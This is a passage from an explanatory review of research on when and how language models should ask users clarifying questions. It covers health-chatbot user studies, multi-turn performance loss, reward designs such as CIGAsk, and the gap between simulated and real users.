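| Fit to the user's situation | Wayfinding AI higher | Preferred Wayfinding AI |
| Understanding of the user's goal | Wayfinding AI higher | Preferred Wayfinding AI |
| Efficiency | Wayfinding AI higher | No clear preference |
| Ease of use | No clear difference | No clear preference |
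| Help in achieving the goal | Not rated | No clear preference |
| Choice for a future topic | Not rated | No clear preference |

The last row makes the result less striking, because people found the chatbot that asked questions more helpful but did not clearly prefer to use it next time. Perhaps the extra effort offset the better answers for some of them, but the ratings can't show whether it did.

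Wayfinding AI asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, and the ordinary model did so in 8.0%. When people wanted to know what was causing their symptoms, conversations averaged 4.96 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the ordinary model, so the questions took users one or two extra turns. For other health questions, the averages were 3.43 and 4.44, a difference that could be chance. These averages cover only the people who chose to share their conversations.

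Sayres and colleagues did not measure accuracy. A chatbot that asks about someone's infections and injuries may seem to understand them better and still give wrong advice. They also can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the layout, since only Wayfinding AI had two columns. Its second column always showed a provisional answer, so nobody had to wait for one, and the preference they found is for getting an answer and a question together. Only the first study, with ten people, tested whether users would accept not getting an answer at first.

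### When information arrives in pieces

Another drawback of asking is that a model may use information less well when it arrives over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this on 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving school mathematics problems. They split each instruction into pieces. For example, one problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, given the rate at which he makes them and the rate at which they melt. The split version begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then gives the numbers one at a time.

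A small model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction and compared three conditions: the original instruction, all the pieces in one message, and the pieces spread over a conversation.

With all the pieces in one message, the models scored 95.1% as high as with the original instruction, so splitting and rewording it lowered scores only slightly. When the pieces were spread over several messages, scores were 39% lower on average, and every model did worse on every task. The strongest lost about as much as the weakest, with Gemini 2.5 Pro down by 35.5% and the smallest Llama model by 37.5%. Two models that reason before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

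The models lost more consistency than capability. Laban and Hayashi compared good runs with bad ones on the same instruction. The score at the 90th percentile, close to the best a model could do, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew by 112%, to about 50 points out of 100. The same request could therefore get a good result or a poor one, depending on how the conversation went.

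The researchers trace much of the loss to early answers. The models tended to propose a full solution before they had the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep parts of that solution after the user had supplied the right details. The problem therefore comes more from guessing too soon than from asking. A model that asked for everything it needed before answering would have no early mistakes to keep, though the experiment did not test that separately.

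The result also weakens the case for stating an assumption. The formula 2 + 8q assumes that a model gives the right answer once the user has corrected it. If the model sometimes still relies on its first attempt, a correction is less useful. In a smaller test with 31 instructions and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, results became much less reliable even when the information was split across only two messages.

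Repeating the information helped in part. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| The pieces over several messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The same, with each message repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| The pieces over several messages, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

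In both the second and last rows, the latest message to the model listed all the pieces. In the last row, the model's input also included the earlier conversation, with its own wrong attempts, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than in the second. A system that asks questions could avoid much of this loss by combining the user's replies into one complete request and giving it to the model in a new conversation, much as the questioning program of Abbasian and colleagues did.

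The drop may be larger or smaller in ordinary use. The simulated user revealed facts in small pieces whether or not the model asked for them, while a real user may answer three questions in one message. But the model always had all the facts by the end of the simulated conversation, which often doesn't happen in real ones, and on tasks with a single right answer it could try again after each new piece.

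The models also date from 2025 or earlier. In a newer test on the freelance software jobs that Li, Wang and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Luna did worse after questioning the client than when it had the complete requirements from the start. This may be partly because Luna received the requirements in pieces, but it may also have failed to ask about some of them. Giving Luna a written summary of everything the client had told it, in a new conversation, would separate the two explanations.

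## Training models to ask useful questions

The simplest way to get a model to ask questions is to instruct it to, but in early tests this often made its answers worse. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into consultations. A model received a patient's age, sex and main complaint, together with a multiple-choice question about the case. At each turn it could either answer the multiple-choice question or ask a simulated patient for more information. The patient was a second model that replied with facts from the full record.

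Letting four models ask questions lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3%, compared with answering immediately from the same starting facts. GPT-4 improved, but in most cases none of the models asked anything. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 on the larger of two tests.

| What GPT-3.5 did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answered from the starting facts | 45.6% |
| Chose at each turn whether to ask or answer | 42.2% |
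| Rated its confidence at each turn and asked if it was low | 50.2% |
| Answered from the full record | 55.8% |

GPT-3.5 often repeated questions or asked for facts that the record did not contain. When the researchers removed the repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, accuracy was 5.7 points higher than in the second row and 2.3 points higher than in the first. The patient's replies were therefore useful, but GPT-3.5 used them poorly in a dialogue. Laban and Hayashi saw a similar loss when facts arrived over several messages.

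In the third row, GPT-3.5 rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down its reasons. This closed about half the gap between having only the starting facts and having the full record. Writing down reasons mainly improved the questions, with little effect on their timing. In one example, a model noted that a patient had not mentioned liver disease, then asked about yellow skin and dark urine. The researchers tried several confidence thresholds and reported the best result, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

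A similar instruction worked better with newer models. In November 2026, the developers of a medical model told four models to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask focused questions when needed, state their assumptions and check the request for mistaken premises. With this instruction, all four scored higher on HealthBench Professional, which grades replies to conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chatbot. Longer replies tend to meet more of the grading criteria, but the gains remained after a correction for length.

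The two results are compatible. GPT-3.5 failed to use what the user said next, and HealthBench Professional doesn't test this because it grades a single reply. The newer instruction also covers assumptions and premises, and those parts may account for some of the improvement.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Training can reward a model for the result of its question. Zhang and colleagues, who suspected that rating only the next reply discourages questions, tried this on small models. For each training question they had several correct answers from different annotators, and they treated each answer as a user who meant something different. The method has five steps:

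1. A model writes six clarifying questions, and another version of it writes one direct answer.
2. A simulated user for each correct answer replies to each clarifying question.
3. The model answers again, using that reply.
4. A program scores each clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. It scores the direct answer in the same way.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring response in each pair more likely. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

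Suppose three people ask, "Who won the US Open tennis?" Two mean the men's event and one means the women's. Naming the men's champion satisfies two of them. If the model knows both champions, asking "Which event?" satisfies all three, so training favours asking. If the model doesn't know the women's champion, asking also satisfies only two people, and training favours the direct answer when the two are tied. The method therefore discourages questions whose replies the model couldn't use. A rater who sees only the first response can't tell these two cases apart.

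Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well the models' answers matched the set of answers the users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, plus ratings of the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
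| The same, plus scores for the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last two rows differ in both the timing of the judgement and the information used to make it. The ratings in the third row came from a general model of human preferences with no access to the correct answers, while the scores in the fourth row were calculated using those answers. This extra information may explain some of the fourth row's advantage.

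The simulated users may also have revealed too much about the answers. Asking clarifying questions raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions can help a model recall an answer. But the simulated user could see the intended answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, other replies may still have hinted at it.

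The models in the table that ask questions do so every time. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 to choose between asking and answering, it learned much less about when to ask than about what to ask. It scored only 24.3, and its choices agreed with the annotators' labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that rewards the two skills separately. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the better ones more likely. The paper's main example is a question about a company's accounts: "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The model receives a table with one figure for 2018 and another for 2019, and the user means 2019.

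The model attempts each question five times and can ask up to three clarifying questions per attempt. GPT-4o plays the user. It is given the user's intended meaning but instructed to answer only what the model asks, reveal no figures and push back if a question is vague. Each attempt can earn three rewards.

The first is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the final answer matches the correct one.

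The second measures how much the user's reply helped. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

The program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3.

The third is a bonus or penalty that depends on whether annotators had labelled the question ambiguous.

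| Annotators' label | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the frozen copy gives the 2019 figure a probability of 0.4 without a reply and 0.8 once the user has named the year. The gain is log(0.8 / 0.4) ≈ 0.69, which adds about 0.21 to the combined reward.

| Attempt | Final answer | 0.3 × gain | Bonus | Total |
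|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the 2019 figure | 1 | none | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Guesses another figure | 0 | none | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| Asks "Could you provide more context?", then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.30 |
| Asks "Which period are you asking about?", then answers correctly | 1 | 0.21 | +0.3 | 1.51 |

The totals are simplified, because the program first compares each attempt's gain with the gains of the other attempts, and only then combines it with the other rewards. The last two questions come from the study. The user answered the vague one by repeating the original request, and the model then gave a figure that matched neither year.

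The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that offers the choice of asking | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
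| CIGAsk without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

With the prompt alone, the model asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. The ambiguity bonus did the most to teach it when to ask, while the reward for gain made its questions more useful. The answer score fell to 0.607 when the model in training, rather than the frozen copy, scored its questions.

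The model asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so if the test had the same mix, roughly three in five of the model's clarifying questions were needless. The rewards may be partly responsible. A reply that makes the correct answer much more likely can add as much as 0.6 to the reward, twice the penalty for asking about a clear question. Removing the reward for gain reduced needless questions, but also useful ones.

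The same training produced a much more selective model when applied to Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. That model asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones, so only about one in six of its requests would have been unnecessary. Its answer score was 0.774, almost as high as Qwen's. All these figures come from single training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

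CIGAsk also improved Qwen's results when the researchers retrained the model on two other sets of questions. On AbgCoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, the answer score was 0.724, compared with 0.638 after training on example conversations. On AmbigNQ, where 79% of the questions are ambiguous, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 10.9% to 51.1%.

Applying the skill to unfamiliar datasets without retraining is a harder test. On two sets of trivia and search questions that it had never trained on, the PACIFIC model asked clarifying questions in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases. When given "who won oscar for best director this month", it replied, "Which year are you asking about?" Li, Wu and Meng consider this reply sensible. It would be for a model with no access to the date, but a model that received the date could work out the year. The model had learned that years are often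 missing, but its training had not taught it to look for the year anywhere except in the user's reply.

### When the user will answer only a few questions

The order of questions matters when a user may stop replying at any moment. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of the value-of-asking formula. It adds that a question can also be worth asking because its answer makes a later question useful.

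Suppose a lockdown rule allows someone to visit their grandmother only if she needs care *and* nobody else can provide it. One in five people who ask about visiting has a grandmother who needs care, and in half of those cases nobody else can provide it. A permitted visit is worth 10, a forbidden one −20, and staying at home 0.

If the model asks only whether she needs care and the answer is yes, the visit has a 50% chance of being permitted. Its average value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the advice is still to stay at home. The advice is the same if the answer is no, so the question has no value on its own. Asking only whether someone else can help has no value either, so a model that judged each question separately would ask neither. Asking both identifies the one asker in ten who may go, for an average gain of 1 point before subtracting the penalty for asking.

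Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to choose questions for a whole conversation, using requests for pictures. They took 479 long descriptions of photographs, and a model split each one into separate details, such as the colour of a car. It then hid between 1 and 15 details and turned the rest into an ordinary request. An assistant, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote a description for an image generator. The reward was

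reward = hidden details recovered / details hidden

so an assistant that recovered 6 of 10 hidden details earned 0.6. For each request, the training compared 32 attempts with one another. If the assistant could guess a detail without asking, most attempts would include it, so the guess gave none of them an advantage.

During training, the assistant could ask one question for every hidden detail. One version trained with a patient user who answered every question, and another with an impatient user who could stop at any point. On 78 new descriptions with a patient user, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the version trained with patient users recovered 78.2%. Without asking questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the training had improved the assistant's questions, not its guesses.

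Training an assistant on impatient users did not make it better at questioning them. It recovered 65.9% of the details from impatient test users, while the assistant trained on patient users recovered 69.1%. Both assistants also tended to stop asking too early when they could choose when to stop, which lowered their scores by 7 to 13 points on average. This is unsurprising, since neither could choose how many questions to ask during training.

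The researchers then tested the assistant on 76 people. Each person tried to recreate six photographs, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. They wrote their own requests and could stop answering whenever they liked.

| Average per picture | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
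| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got better results in less time, although the gains were small on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. A program measured the similarity, so nobody knows whether the participants would have noticed the improvement. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer. People may have stopped sooner because they had already said what mattered, as the researchers suggest, or because the longer questions tired them.

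### Simulated users and real people

All three training methods rely on simulated users who know the missing fact and answer willingly, as did the earlier test that used a knowledge graph to question patients.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks to measure how simulated users differ from real ones. The models gave complete information too early, showed little real uncertainty and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. Stronger models were not reliably more realistic customers. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites similar findings that simulated searchers and school pupils know more than real ones would.

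Training an assistant with unrealistic simulated users can fail to improve it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the assistants in ordinary conversations. When the simulated user was a role-playing model, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time when the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots.

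Yet the picture assistant helped real people, even though its simulated user was also a role-playing model. The task may explain the difference. Participants could see the photograph throughout, so like the simulated user, they could look up any detail the assistant asked about. Suh and colleagues tested open conversation, where a user's reactions vary far more. Health questions fall somewhere in between, since a patient can say whether they are pregnant but may not know which of their tablets is an anticoagulant.

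Wrong replies also interfere with training. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions. The small model's reply matched what the user meant in only one of eight conversations checked. A good question brings little reward if the reply is wrong, so the assistant learns that asking doesn't help. Simulated users who sometimes say they are unsure might prepare an assistant better for real patients.

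### Events that no training example mentions

These methods reward a model for finding gaps that someone has already identified. Zhang and colleagues took the possible meanings from annotators, CIGAsk needs a label for every question, and the picture assistant could earn credit only for details in the original description. If nobody thought of a circumstance, no simulated user has it in mind, so the model earns no reward for asking about it.

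Such training could even make a model less likely to detect a new emergency. Suppose developers had used CIGAsk in 2019 with the question about visiting a grandmother. Annotators would probably have labelled the question clear, and training would have penalized the model by 0.3 each time it asked whether anything prevented the visit. By April 2020 the label would have been wrong, but the model would still have tended not to ask.

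The size of the bonus also discourages questions about rare events. If p is the probability that a question is ambiguous, asking earns an average bonus of 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p), and not asking earns −0.3p. Asking is better only when p is above one third. A model that estimated a 5% chance of some obstacle to the visit would earn a lower average bonus by asking about it, however much harm the visit might do. The reward for the final answer doesn't correct this, because it is the same for a dangerous mistake as for any other wrong answer.

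A general habit of asking might carry over to new situations. "Has anything changed recently that could affect the visit?" can uncover a lockdown, a flood or a rail strike without naming any of them. CIGAsk's question about the Oscars shows that a model can apply a familiar kind of question to a new subject, but questions with a missing year were already common in its training data. The studies used trivia, financial tables, short passages and photographs, so they provide no evidence about unfamiliar events.

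Developers could train models to check whether current events affect an answer. They could collect everyday questions whose answers changed because of storms, strikes, product recalls and new laws, mix in the same questions from ordinary days, and let the model search as well as ask. To find out whether the habit generalizes, they would leave one kind of event, such as epidemics, out of the training and then test the model on an invented outbreak. If it checked for current advice no more often than a model without this training, it would have learned to check only for the kinds of event in its examples.
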